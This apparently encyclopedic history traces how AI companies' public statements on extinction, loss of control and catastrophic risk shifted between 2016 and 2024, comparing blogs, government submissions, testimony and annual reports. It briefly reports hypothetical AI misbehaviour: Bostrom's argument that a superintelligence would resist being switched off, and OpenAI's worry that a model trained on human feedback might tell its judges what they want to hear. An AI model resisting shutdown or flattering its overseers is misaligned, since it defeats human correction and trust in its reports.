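# How AI companies' public statements about AI risk changed between 2016 and 2024

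## What companies said, to whom, and why their motives are disputed

Between 2016 and 2024, some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to say publicly that the technology might one day escape human control, or might kill very large numbers of people. Other AI companies avoided the subject or dismissed it. A company's risk narrative is what it tells the public about what could go wrong with AI, how badly, and who should prevent it. Observers still disagree about why these narratives changed.

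The best-known instance is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It said that "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* stresses that they did so voluntarily. Futurism saw "more than a hint of irony" in Altman's signature, given what his company was building.

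The statement is puzzling because anyone who believed it had a reason to stop work, and anyone who did not had a commercial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had already offered an answer that month in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave two reasons for building AI far more capable than people. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought that stopping the work would be risky and close to impossible, because the cost falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. Their answer is coherent, but people still dispute their motives because it also suits a company with a product to sell.

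### Four terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. OpenAI described this problem in July 2023, when it announced a new research team. It wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The term "superalignment" plays on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

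In the May post, the three OpenAI founders wrote, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, from any cause.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths or comparable damage, whether from a person misusing an AI system or from the system itself misbehaving. OpenAI opened its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities, by writing that "the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI has fallen far short" of what the company thought necessary. In a footnote, OpenAI defined these risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people, and it included existential risk.

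Present harms are those people have already seen from AI in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and fraud. Microsoft warned its shareholders of some of these harms in its annual report for the year to June 2018: "AI algorithms may be flawed. Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information."

"Loss of control" refers to a cause of harm, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how severe the harm is. A company can therefore discuss catastrophic risk at length and mean only that a terrorist might use its model to make a weapon.

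### The companies

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft became the main outside investor. OpenAI sold no shares to the public in these years, so it never filed a 10-K, the annual report that publicly traded companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. Alphabet, its parent company since 2015, is publicly traded and filed a 10-K every year. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its labs to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind files no 10-K of its own, so anything investors learned about it came through Alphabet's.

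Microsoft, founded in 1975 and publicly traded since 1986, filed a 10-K each summer throughout the period. From 2019 it also had a large financial interest in OpenAI, whose leaders talked about AI very differently from Microsoft's leaders.

Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students founded Facebook in 2004. The company went public in 2012 and changed its name to Meta in 2021. It filed an annual report (Form 10-K) in every year covered here, and Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes throughout. Since 2023, Meta has let outsiders download many of its AI models, which gives it a particular stake in any rule about who may release which models.

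Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the youngest of these companies, in 2021. Amazon and Google later invested heavily in it. The company remained private through 2024 and filed no annual 10-K reports.

The companies differed widely in how much they said about extreme risks from AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks, judged that Anthropic and its leaders raise them regularly, OpenAI does so sometimes, and Google and Meta rarely do, although DeepMind's leaders often discuss them in interviews. The differences are long-standing. In 2016, when an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical," according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*.

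OpenAI and Anthropic talked most about extinction, but securities law never required them to report to shareholders. The companies that did have to report mostly said little about extinction. Differences between blogs and annual reports may therefore reflect which companies wrote them.

### Blogs, policy submissions and annual reports

A company chooses the subject, date and tone of posts on its own blog, and it writes them for potential hires, customers and the press at once. OpenAI's Superalignment post, for example, warned in its second paragraph that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, later assured users that work on the safety of ChatGPT would continue, and ended with a job advertisement telling machine-learning experts that "this is your time to make the switch". Reporters picked up the warning at once. *ChatGPT-maker says it is doubling down on preventing AI from 'going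 rogue'*, a Reuters story published by Inquirer, quotes the lines on extinction and on AI going rogue. Later in 2023 OpenAI used another post about severe risks to run a contest. It invited readers to describe dangers it might have missed, offered $25,000 in credits for its products to each of up to ten winners, and said it would look for job candidates among the best entrants.

A policy submission is a written comment, letter or testimony to a government body or legislature. Because these bodies can impose rules, a company has reason to appear responsible and to steer them towards rules it can accept. Some of OpenAI's submissions were frank about large dangers. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry told a US Senate forum that he would speak about safety "with a specific focus on catastrophic risk" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). In a paper for the British government's AI Safety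 Summit that same season, OpenAI listed dangers it meant to track, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves without human help.

Company leaders can also be more guarded with lawmakers than with other audiences. In January 2023, Altman was asked for his worst case and answered "lights out for all of us". Lovely points out that when Altman was asked a similar question under oath before a Senate committee four months later, he did not mention extinction. This is only one pair of answers from one person, but it shows why a record of what was said should include the audience.

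The 10-K is different because the law governs what goes into it. According to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's investor education office, companies may not make materially false or misleading statements in it or leave out facts that readers need to avoid being misled. The chief executive and chief financial officer must both certify its accuracy. The "Risk Factors" section covers the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The section addresses AI's possible effects on the shareholder's investment, and includes harm to anyone else only if it could affect that investment. So in 2018 Microsoft presented biased data as a source of "competitive harm, legal liability, and brand or reputational harm" to itself.

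A company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if the danger arrives, so listing it as a risk factor doesn't prove that the company takes it seriously. In *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, the law firm White & Case calls well-drafted risk factors crucial to a defence against fraud claims. As a result, companies pad their risk factors. When the SEC revised its rules, it complained in the Federal Register (2020) about generic risks that companies copy from others in their industry. It cited research showing that the word count of risk factor sections grew by more than half between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the 10-K grew by about a tenth. The researchers said companies listed immaterial risks because they feared litigation.

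A 10-K is likely to overstate ordinary hazards and omit extraordinary ones. A biased hiring tool can lead to a lawsuit and a fall in the share price, but investors can't avoid human extinction by buying a different stock. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of US-listed companies that mention AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though many of the entries were generic.

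### The debate before 2016

The idea that AI might end humanity originated outside company press offices. Its most influential statement was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* Bostrom argued that such a system, with almost any goal, would find it useful to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people would need to work out how to control it before anyone built it.

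Prominent people quickly took up the argument. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, collects warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and notes that Musk gave $10 million for research on the danger. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. They could sign without much discomfort because the letter did not mention extinction and asked only for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial".

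Altman went much further a few weeks later, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Following Bostrom, whose book he recommended, he argued that a machine could wipe people out without malice, because it was pursuing some other goal and did not care about them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also recalled from his student days in a Stanford AI laboratory that programs often reached their goals in ways nobody predicted.

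In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and thought the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get human approval each time a program was to improve itself, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He doubted that these measures would stop anything but accidental errors. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, and "minimal drag on innovation". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) noted that he had usually thought technology was over-regulated. Its headline suggests that such calls were already common.

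Both sides in the later dispute can use these posts as evidence. Altman had no AI product to protect when he wrote them. He especially thanked Dario Amodei for reading the drafts, so the future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact on the subject six years before Anthropic existed. But by June 2015, OpenAI was already in preparation, and Lovely records Altman saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

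When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders described the danger in milder terms. An interviewer asked whether giving everyone powerful AI would also empower people who wanted to do harm. Altman replied that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, objected that both sides of the interview kept asking who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as though it were an appliance. In less than a year, Altman had shifted his emphasis from loss of control to misuse, at least when speaking for a company.

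### Rival explanations

One explanation is that companies warned of disaster to obtain favourable regulation. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Licences and audits cost a large company little relative to its revenue but can keep a small rival out of the market. Another version is that companies want hardly any rules, and that talk of distant dangers makes their executives the natural experts, who then recommend that the industry regulate itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out this second argument step by step and questions whether executives became prominent because of talk of extinction.

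Both versions predict that a company's position on an actual bill will depend on how much the bill would cost it compared with its rivals, regardless of how much the bill would reduce the danger. A company that sincerely believed in the danger, or was using it as marketing, would have no reason to behave that way. The prediction is hard to test. In May 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect AI projects above a high capability threshold, with no licences or audits below it. This would have burdened OpenAI and a handful of its largest competitors and spared start-ups, the opposite of what regulatory capture predicts, but it would also have spared every product OpenAI was then selling.

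Another explanation is that companies talked about risk to recruit researchers and market their products. Skilled researchers were scarce, and some already worried about superintelligence, so a company that called it one of the most important unsolved problems gave them a reason to apply. Investors and customers might conclude that a product powerful enough to end the world must work very well. *Examining Popular Arguments* includes the claim that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, and asks for evidence that it does. Frightened customers may not buy, however. If this explanation is right, alarming language should increase with hiring drives and product launches and fade once the company's main customers dislike it, regardless of what legislatures are doing or what researchers have recently discovered.

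Sincere updating means that the words changed because the leaders' beliefs did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, is the clearest case of someone describing such a change. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he left Google in May 2023 and explained that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. But Hinton had to leave his company to speak freely, so his case is stronger evidence about him than about Google. If a company's leaders updated sincerely, their private messages should show the same fears at the same dates as the public statements, and the company should accept losses because of those fears. A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling superintelligence would qualify if OpenAI kept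 it.

Altman's record complicates the idea of updating, because he had described the danger in 2015 and so could not have discovered it in 2023. His estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive had changed. In 2015 he called it "probably still decades away", and in 2023 he and his co-founders found it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Someone can hold the same fear throughout and speak of it more often as the event comes closer.

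Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites private conversations and old statements about AI risk to defend the founders' sincerity, and adds that the industry has mostly fought regulation. But the founders could be sincere and still have other motives. Altman could fear superintelligence, notice that saying so helped him hire, and prefer the rules that OpenAI could most easily afford. The dispute is over what made the companies' language change and why it differed between audiences.

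### Why counting words is not enough

Counting how often words such as "extinction" appear in a company's documents each year can track the change in its statements, but it does not show which of the three explanations is right. In the Superalignment post, for example, OpenAI warned of extinction, called for "new institutions for governance" and advertised jobs, all in the space of a page. We would expect the word "extinction" in that post under any of the three explanations, so its presence does not favour one over the others.

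Counts can also change without any change in beliefs. If a company sets up a safety team that publishes, the count rises because there are more documents. Companies also change the terms they use for risk. In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk to include existential risk. In April 2025, its revised *Preparedness Framework* instead defined "severe harm", which starts at the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A search for the older terms would suggest that concern had fallen, when only the wording may have changed.

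A company's silence about a risk is also hard to interpret. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing anything about it. Of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The gap might reflect what executives believe, or it might equally reflect the fact that people can sue under discrimination law. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it up.

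Counts can still show in which year a company's language changed and in which kind of document. A historian can compare that with the timing of bills, product launches, hiring drives and research results.

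## What companies told the US government, 2016 to 2019

On 27 June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, invited anyone to submit views on AI by 22 July. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) provides a useful baseline for this history because every company faced the same questions and the same 2,000-word limit. OSTP listed eleven topics, including law, jobs, research gaps and training data. Topic 3 was "the safety and control issues for AI".

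Because the government had asked about topic 3, a company's silence on it is somewhat more telling than silence on a company blog. But OSTP allowed respondents to skip topics and said it appreciated brevity, and 2,000 words spread over eleven topics comes to about 180 words each. "Control" was also a vague term. A company could write about brakes and audit logs without discussing the machine Bostrom described, which resists being switched off.

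OSTP received 161 responses, according to the two officials who announced their release that September (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The office was open to the subject of AI safety. It had hosted a workshop on safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University in June, and its final report recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on controlling advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

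Kyle Bogosian, a Tulane University student who had been at the workshop, wrote in his own response that many people there, including Ed Felten of OSTP, worried that popular fears could reduce support for AI research. If his account is right, a company writing to OSTP that July had reason to expect officials to respond better to a sober discussion of controlling AI than to a frightening one.

### Google, Microsoft and IBM

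Google set aside the long-term part of the question in its reply, which was published in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The company wrote that AI is "not a speculative science-fiction technology but a practical software engineering tool". It complained that much of the debate was speculative and focused on "potential long-term implications and theoretical edge cases", and said that researchers had a lot to work out before society would confront such hypothetical questions.

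Google preferred to talk about the next five to ten years. It wanted to keep research open, bring a wider range of people into the field and concentrate on "tangible problems", which included safety and bias. It acknowledged concerns about using these systems safely and pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper its researchers had just written with others about how machine-learning systems can cause accidents. Google did not mention DeepMind, whose founders had signed the open letter on AI research in 2015.

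The Future of Life Institute also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in its response to OSTP, but it was more pessimistic than Google. It said that future systems would become too complex for people to understand, while the pressure to be efficient would push people into depending on them and "ceding control to these systems". It cited the paper on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that do more than anyone can check, and called the problem unsolved. Google presented the paper as an example of the rigorous engineering research that it thought could address such problems, though it admitted that errors would emerge. The institute treated the paper as early work on a problem that would grow as the systems improved. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, went on to run Anthropic and become a leading figure in the debate over extinction risk.

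Microsoft gave control more room. David Heiner, its deputy general counsel, said the company's reply corresponded most closely to a range of topics that included topic 3, and he drew heavily on a talk that Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, had given in connection with the June workshop. Horvitz wanted fail-safe systems, which do little or no harm when something goes wrong. The difficulty is that designers can't list every failure in advance, so a system also has to cope with what he called "unknown unknowns". Microsoft described several ways to attempt this:

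- The system can choose a more cautious action even when that gives up some of the possible benefit.
- It can monitor its own performance for anomalies and then call in a person or shut down safely.
- Developers can run several different models on the same problem, so that they do not rely on the blind spots of one.

Microsoft said that all of this needed much more research, and asked whether the field needed "a general theory of safety". It gave the modest example of a car that nudges an inattentive driver before a dangerous stretch of road. It also proposed six principles for AI, including one that called for "algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm". That comes close to the subject of loss of control, but "undo" implies an accident that people can still reverse, and loss of control means that they no longer can.

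IBM sent OSTP a link to an essay on its own website. Guru Banavar, who signed for the company, summarised the essay on an IBM blog. Banavar (2016) wrote in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems were powerful tools that called for great care, and that people would come to trust them through experience, as they had learned to trust that a car stops when they brake. According to FedScoop's *Experts*, IBM also called for a system of best practices, including "alignment with social norms and values", accountability for algorithms, and privacy.

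People can learn from experience how far to trust a machine when its failures are frequent and minor, but this helps little if the first failure might be serious. IBM also described AI in terms that obscured this possibility. It preferred to speak of augmented human intelligence, and its researchers' essay, as quoted by WRAL TechWire, described "a partnership between people and machines". If AI is defined as an extension of the person using it, there is no separate agent for that person to lose control of.

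In 2017 IBM went from omitting AI risks to denying them. David Kenny, who ran its Watson business, wrote an open letter to Congress about "fearful prophets" who imagined mass unemployment or even an AI "overlord". Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* quotes his response: "I must disagree with these dystopian views." He cited IBM's experience of building and applying Watson. IBM had a commercial reason to take this position, since it was selling AI to hospitals and banks, whose managers were unlikely to buy a product that its own maker called a menace. Someone who had built Watson and seen its limits might also have honestly held this view.

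### Smaller firms, trade groups and the public

Chris Nicholson of Skymind, an AI start-up, told OSTP he would address four topics, and control was not one of them. In the sectors that automation hit hardest, he predicted, "Unemployment, drug use and suicides will go up, along with political instability." A general reluctance to alarm officials therefore can't explain why he left out control. He may have thought the problem was remote, or he may have had nothing to add.

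Talla, another AI company, did answer topic 3, but its reply was entirely about education. Byron Galbraith, writing for the company, described control to mean that parents and teachers could find out why a program had made a decision about a child, and that vendors obeyed the laws on children's data. The government's phrase was so broad that a count of companies that "addressed safety and control" would include Talla and exclude Skymind, although neither discussed a machine that acts against its makers' wishes.

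Two trade groups took a firmer position. The Software & Information Industry Association said that the policy issues AI raised "are not new and they are not insurmountable". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose numbered answers skipped topic 3, said that research was then focused on practical uses of AI "rather than the development of an artificial general intelligence commonly portrayed in science fiction". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The association's description did not fit every laboratory in the field. Four months later, OpenAI told the Senate that AI was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones".

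Some responses to OSTP raised extreme outcomes, mostly those from respondents that weren't selling AI products. A man who gave his affiliation as "Citizen" asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?" The Future of Life Institute wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related work, and policies that would discourage developers from racing one another. Some think tanks dismissed extreme scenarios, so companies that found the subject awkward could leave that to them. The Niskanen Center advised officials to "avoid speaking of hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios", and FedScoop reports that the Center for Data Innovation asked OSTP to dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI would "eradicate the human race".

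The industry's requests were similar. Google asked for research funding, more computer science education and diplomatic support for flexible copyright law abroad. It also wanted "a cautious and nuanced regulatory approach", in which existing agencies would oversee particular uses and industry bodies would handle some of the oversight. Microsoft asked for research funding and more meetings like those OSTP had been holding, which it thought might lead to "more meaningful regulations". The software association argued that existing discrimination law already covered AI and that requiring bias audits of every statistical model would be too broad. The computer and communications association wanted the government to consult existing agencies before considering new rules.

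Neither Google nor Microsoft asked for licensing or inspection of advanced systems, although Altman had publicly proposed something similar the year before. This is some evidence against the idea that large technology companies were already using talk of danger to obtain rules that suited them. The government had practically invited them to do so in 2016, but they played down the danger and asked for light regulation. However, Congress wasn't drafting an AI law at the time, so companies had little legislation to shape. Research funding was more attainable, and raising alarm might have put it at risk.

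### The Senate hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016 a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, thought it was the first hearing Congress had held on AI, according to *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) by the Computing Research Association, an organisation of research departments and laboratories. Horvitz spoke for Microsoft. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, spoke for that company, which was a nonprofit less than a year old.

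Horvitz spent much of his written statement on medicine and transport. He cited estimates that preventable errors in American hospitals kill at least 250,000 patients a year, and that road accidents kill 1.2 million people a year worldwide. He described both as problems that AI could help to reduce.

In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) turned to the control of AI systems after discussing jobs. He wrote that learning systems might take "costly, unintended actions" because of an attack or because they met situations nobody had prepared them for. He then mentioned fears that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He did not say who held these fears or whether he shared them, only that such concerns "frame directions for R&D".

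Horvitz had in mind research on verification and control theory. Verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program will stay within set limits. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots, can guarantee safe operation up to a chosen probability of failure if the designers' assumptions about the world hold. That condition matters because, as Horvitz also warned, systems from the laboratory "can be surprised by unexpected situations in the open world". He added that as systems gain autonomy, their values should match those of the people around them, and he raised the possibility that AI could manipulate people without their noticing.

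Most of these elements would have been familiar to readers of Bostrom's book. Horvitz presented them as a research programme and did not discuss what would follow if the research failed. His requests were also mild. He asked for public money for research, better access to government data, worker retraining, and guidelines that might later become formal industry standards so long as they did "not impede innovation".

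OpenAI's Greg Brockman told the senators that its chairmen were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Both had publicly described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, but Brockman did not repeat their warnings. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he compared AI with the internet, whose designers had treated security as an afterthought and left companies such as the retailer Target open to hackers. He said AI developers should therefore "consider safety, security, and ethics as early as possible". He also cautioned against hype, since advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades".

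Brockman asked the government to monitor the field, forecast its progress, sponsor public contests and meet industry regularly, so that laboratories could supply the information officials needed for policy. Altman had proposed a regulator the year before to check companies' progress. Brockman also wanted progress measured, but he did not ask for a regulator. Most of his other requests concerned money and people. He said federal spending on unclassified AI research had been about $1.1 billion in 2015, cited an estimate that the best level of funding for basic research in general was two to four times the actual level, and asked for more university researchers.

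At this early hearing, Microsoft's witness, Horvitz, described more of the loss-of-control problem than OpenAI's witness did, the reverse of what the companies' later reputations would suggest. This is probably partly because of Horvitz's own interest in the subject. He had already written an article with the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich about the rise of concerns over AI, and he cited it in his testimony. Microsoft's reply to OSTP that summer had also drawn on his ideas. In these years, what a company told Washington about AI risk could depend heavily on which employee it sent.

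### OpenAI before the House in 2018

In September 2018, under the next administration, the government again invited comments, this time on an update to its AI research plan. Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services were among those that replied over the following month. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), a page from the office that coordinates federal computing research, collects the comments. OpenAI also made two statements to the House of Representatives in the spring and summer of 2018, which can be compared more closely.

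Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a subcommittee on information technology on 18 April 2018. He said he would discuss ethics, the workforce, and the measurement of AI progress. His sharpest warnings were about misuse. Hackers might automate their attacks, someone might convert cleaning robots to deliver bombs, and face-swapping software could put a politician's face on another person's body. Clark (2018) wrote in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that the implications for propaganda were "chilling and real".

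He briefly discussed the behaviour of AI itself, saying it could make mistakes that "seem alien to its human developers", which could limit its use or cause accidents. He said research on AI safety, in which OpenAI had invested substantially, might deal with some of these mistakes. He asked for more doctoral fellowships, noting that Berkeley had received 2,229 applications for AI doctorates that year and admitted 46 students. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995, and hoped that shared ethical norms would let the country avoid "reactive regulation".

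OpenAI had published its charter, a statement of principles for developing AGI, that same month. Clark's testimony differed from the charter even in how it described OpenAI's mission. The charter gives the mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence" benefits all of humanity, and defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Clark told Congress that the goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" does so. His wording was easier for a newcomer to understand, but it left out OpenAI's expectation that someone would build machines able to do most people's jobs.

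Clark also treated competition differently from the charter. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it, because a race might leave too little time for safety. Clark spoke of competition mostly as something for the United States to win. He wanted the country to "lead development of AI" and to stay a competitive place for inventing and applying it. The two positions are compatible, since a country can lead in ordinary AI research and still avoid a race when AGI is close. But Clark's own text presented only falling behind as a danger, so a member of Congress who read nothing else would not have learned that OpenAI also feared a race.

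OpenAI is unlikely to have been hiding its public views on AGI from Congress, because Clark attached the charter, which set out those views, to his testimony. He said he did so because he wanted private organisations to make a habit of committing themselves publicly to standards. At most, the two texts show a difference in emphasis between what Clark argued for and what he enclosed at the end, where busy readers may not have reached it.

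Ten weeks later, on 26 June, Brockman testified at another House hearing, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) described as a hearing on AGI. This time AGI was the main subject of OpenAI's testimony. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he wrote that the "core danger with AGI" was that it could change the world quickly, so that people might end up somewhere undesirable before they realised where they were heading. He asked whether all humans would "remain meaningful actors in society". He also explained the charter's promise to help a rival project, and warned that a military arms race could press governments into using AGI before anyone had verified that it was safe.

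Brockman also stated the alignment problem directly, saying that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values. He said some people thought it would be easy and others "unimaginably difficult". His example of a system causing harm in blind pursuit of a badly specified goal was Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. This was much milder than Altman's comparison of humanity to bacteria on someone's hands. Brockman did not mention extinction, even though this was OpenAI's frankest testimony of the year.

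Clark and Brockman worked for the same organisation and addressed the same chamber in the same season, but the subject of the hearing had changed. That probably explains more of the contrast than any general policy of soothing politicians. Committees set the agenda, and witnesses largely kept to it. The House Intelligence Committee invited Clark to testify about deepfakes in June 2019. A fair test of whether an audience changes the message would compare the same person's answers to the same question in two settings at about the same time. Altman's two answers about his worst case in 2023 are closer to that than the charter and Clark's testimony are.

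Brockman's two appearances show change over time better, because the speaker and the kind of audience stayed the same. In 2016 he reminded senators how long advanced AI had seemed imminent. In 2018 he said it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction", citing as his reason an OpenAI study of the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. The study found that this had doubled every three and a half months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase in total. He expected the growth to continue for at least five more years, but did not know whether that would be enough for AGI.

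He seems to have changed his forecast sincerely, since he pointed to a measurement and the forecast moved with it. Besides the change of topic, another reason for doubt is that OpenAI stood to benefit from the argument that progress depends on vast computing power. It would need a great deal of money to buy that power, and within a year it had set up its for-profit subsidiary. Although his forecast changed between the hearings, his requests to the government hardly did. In 2018 he again asked for measurement, and also for groundwork for cooperation between countries. He did not ask Congress for rules that would bind OpenAI or its competitors.

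## OpenAI's published language, 2015 to 2024

In July 2023, more than seven years after its launch, OpenAI first wrote about human extinction in one of the main statements of its purpose and plans on its website. Congressional committees choose the subjects of their hearings, but OpenAI alone chose what to publish on its website, so it could have written about extinction there at any time.

### Misuse and races, 2015 to 2019

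In the post that introduced OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave half a sentence to danger (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to grasp, and so was the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly". That wording allows for both a machine that goes wrong by itself and a person who does harm with it, but they did not elaborate on either. Altman had been much blunter about the danger on his own blog that February. The founders' remedy was a leading laboratory that would have no shareholders, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world.

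Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced this post for the Future of Life Institute on the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends with "as possible". It isn't clear when or why "safely" was removed; someone may just have tidied an awkward phrase. But companies can edit their old posts, so a quotation copied from the site today may not be what readers saw at the time.

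OpenAI qualified its promise of openness early on. While it still listed Elon Musk as a sponsor, it wrote on its mission page that it expected to eventually need formal processes for "keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In its April 2018 charter, it predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

The charter's main warning was about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to help a rival, and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival would build AGI within two years. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The charter did not describe what an unsafe AGI might do. Readers of Bostrom could imagine a machine that nobody can switch off, while others might picture something like an aircraft put into service without proper testing.

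Ten months later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) raised concerns about a system the company had already built. It announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word across 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. "Due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", OpenAI would not release the trained model, and it published a much smaller one instead. It thought people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. On familiar subjects the model wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time, but that is good enough for someone who can easily discard the failures.

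Each of these harms requires a person who intends it. GPT-2 did nothing but produce text when prompted, so a warning about loss of control would have been out of place. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, had led the 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. The post therefore probably emphasized misuse because of the system it described, not because its writers lacked interest in unintended harm.

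OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, since other researchers could build the same thing. From May 2019 it released larger versions in stages, sharing the biggest with selected partners first, and it published the full model that November. Researchers usually gain from publishing, so holding the model back is some evidence that OpenAI meant what it wrote. The evidence is weak because the company had no sales to lose at the time, and the original post also invited readers to apply for jobs.

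### From "substantial risks" to extinction, 2022 and 2023

By August 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its language models and writing about how they behaved. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, says that unaligned AGI "could pose substantial risks to humanity" and that solving the alignment problem might require all of humanity to work together.

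They also explained why they expected their main technique to fail eventually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This had worked well so far: people preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained this way, to an ordinary model a hundred times larger. But the technique depends on people's ability to tell good answers from bad. Nobody can easily find every flaw in a large body of code, and a model might learn to tell its judges what they want to hear.

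OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people judge AI output. In one test, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries on average when they could read the model's critical comments. Later, under the plan, AI systems would take over alignment research. OpenAI also raised a serious objection to its own plan, that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use. It wrote that there was "currently no known indefinitely scalable solution", meaning one that would keep working however capable the systems became.

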